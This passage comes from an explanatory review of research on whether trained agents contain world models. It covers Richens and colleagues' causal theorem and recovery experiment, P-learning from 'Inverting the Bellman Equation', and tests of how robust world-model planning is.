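The recovered model predicts the effects of the agent's own actions, which places it at Pearl's second level. But it need not include causal relationships between features of the same state. Richens and colleagues give the example of a state with two variables, X and Y, where X causes Y within one time step. An agent can plan perfectly if it knows the probability of each combination of their values after each action, and almost any such probabilities fit either X causing Y or Y causing X. Coping with new environments therefore requires strictly more causal knowledge than coping with new goals.

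An agent with an accurate world model can still rely on a shortcut. A perfect model of CoinRun's training levels need not predict what happens when the coin is somewhere else, because no sequence of actions leads to such a level. The theorem applies only to states the agent can reach under the environment's existing rules.

Like Richens and Everitt, Richens and colleagues do not claim that the agent uses the model to plan. Their proof requires the agent to observe the whole state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) aims to remove this restriction.

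### Extracting models from agents

Richens and colleagues tried a simpler version of their method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. They gave agents between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience, with ten agents for each amount, then reconstructed the environment's probabilities from the agents' choices alone. The table shows the average error.

| Steps of experience | Goal depth 10 | Goal depth 100 | Goal depth 600 |
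|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.156 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.074 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.032 | 0.031 |

The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which the theorem does not allow. However, these agents chose their actions using explicit models of the environment. The experiment shows that an observer can recover a model from behaviour, but not that an agent without a built-in model develops one.

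*World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows that if an agent is not competent in the real environment, an observer who sees only its policy cannot rule out a false model in which the same behaviour would be competent. For example, a robot that always avoids a safe bridge would be acting sensibly in a world where the bridge was likely to collapse. Richens and colleagues accept a version of this point. They show that if an agent acts consistently with its own beliefs, their method recovers those beliefs, whether or not they are true. The observer has to check the recovered model against the environment to find out whether it is accurate.

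Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence about trained agents in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, where they extract models from agents that learn values. Ordinary Q-learning searches for Q-values that fit the environment, whereas their method, P-learning, keeps the trained agent's Q-values fixed and searches for the environment that fits them. The model's transition probabilities, P, must satisfy the Bellman equation for all the agent's goals at once.

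One goal may not be enough to determine P. In a maze where the only reward is at the exit, a cell's value depends on its distance from the exit. If several cells are three steps from the exit, actions leading to any of them have the same Q-value, so the Q-value can't be used to tell which cell an action leads to. A second goal elsewhere in the maze may separate the cells, because they are probably at different distances from it. In environments with chance events, the general guarantee requires at least as many goals as states.

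In practice, the agents needed fewer goals. In FourRooms, a small grid world, one goal was enough for almost perfect recovery when actions had predictable results, four when wind sometimes moved the agent, and 20 when the agent could be teleported. In Reacher, where the agent controls a simulated robot arm, four goals were enough even though the arm has infinitely many possible positions.

The Reacher agent was trained only to reach positions, but the model extracted from it also predicted the arm's speed accurately. Letcher and colleagues trained new policies entirely inside this model, and these were almost optimal at reaching particular speeds in the real task. The original agent's values therefore contained information about goals it had never been trained on. In MountainCar, agents trained on position and agents trained on speed produced nearly identical models. The researchers also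 found a rank correlation of 0.98 between an agent's performance and the accuracy of its extracted model.

This is the strongest evidence here that ordinary training can produce a world model that nobody built in, but it has limits. P-learning needs the agent's Q-values and the reward function, which an outside observer may not have. If there are too few goals to determine the model, the result depends on P-learning's initial guess, so some of the accuracy could come from the extraction method. The extracted models describe the training environment, so their accuracy does not show that the agents could cope with a different one.

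Even agents with explicit world models often cannot adapt. *stable-worldmodel* (2026) tested planning with several trained models and found that mild visual changes sharply reduced success rates for most of them. A few distracting objects had little effect, but performance fell rapidly as the number increased.
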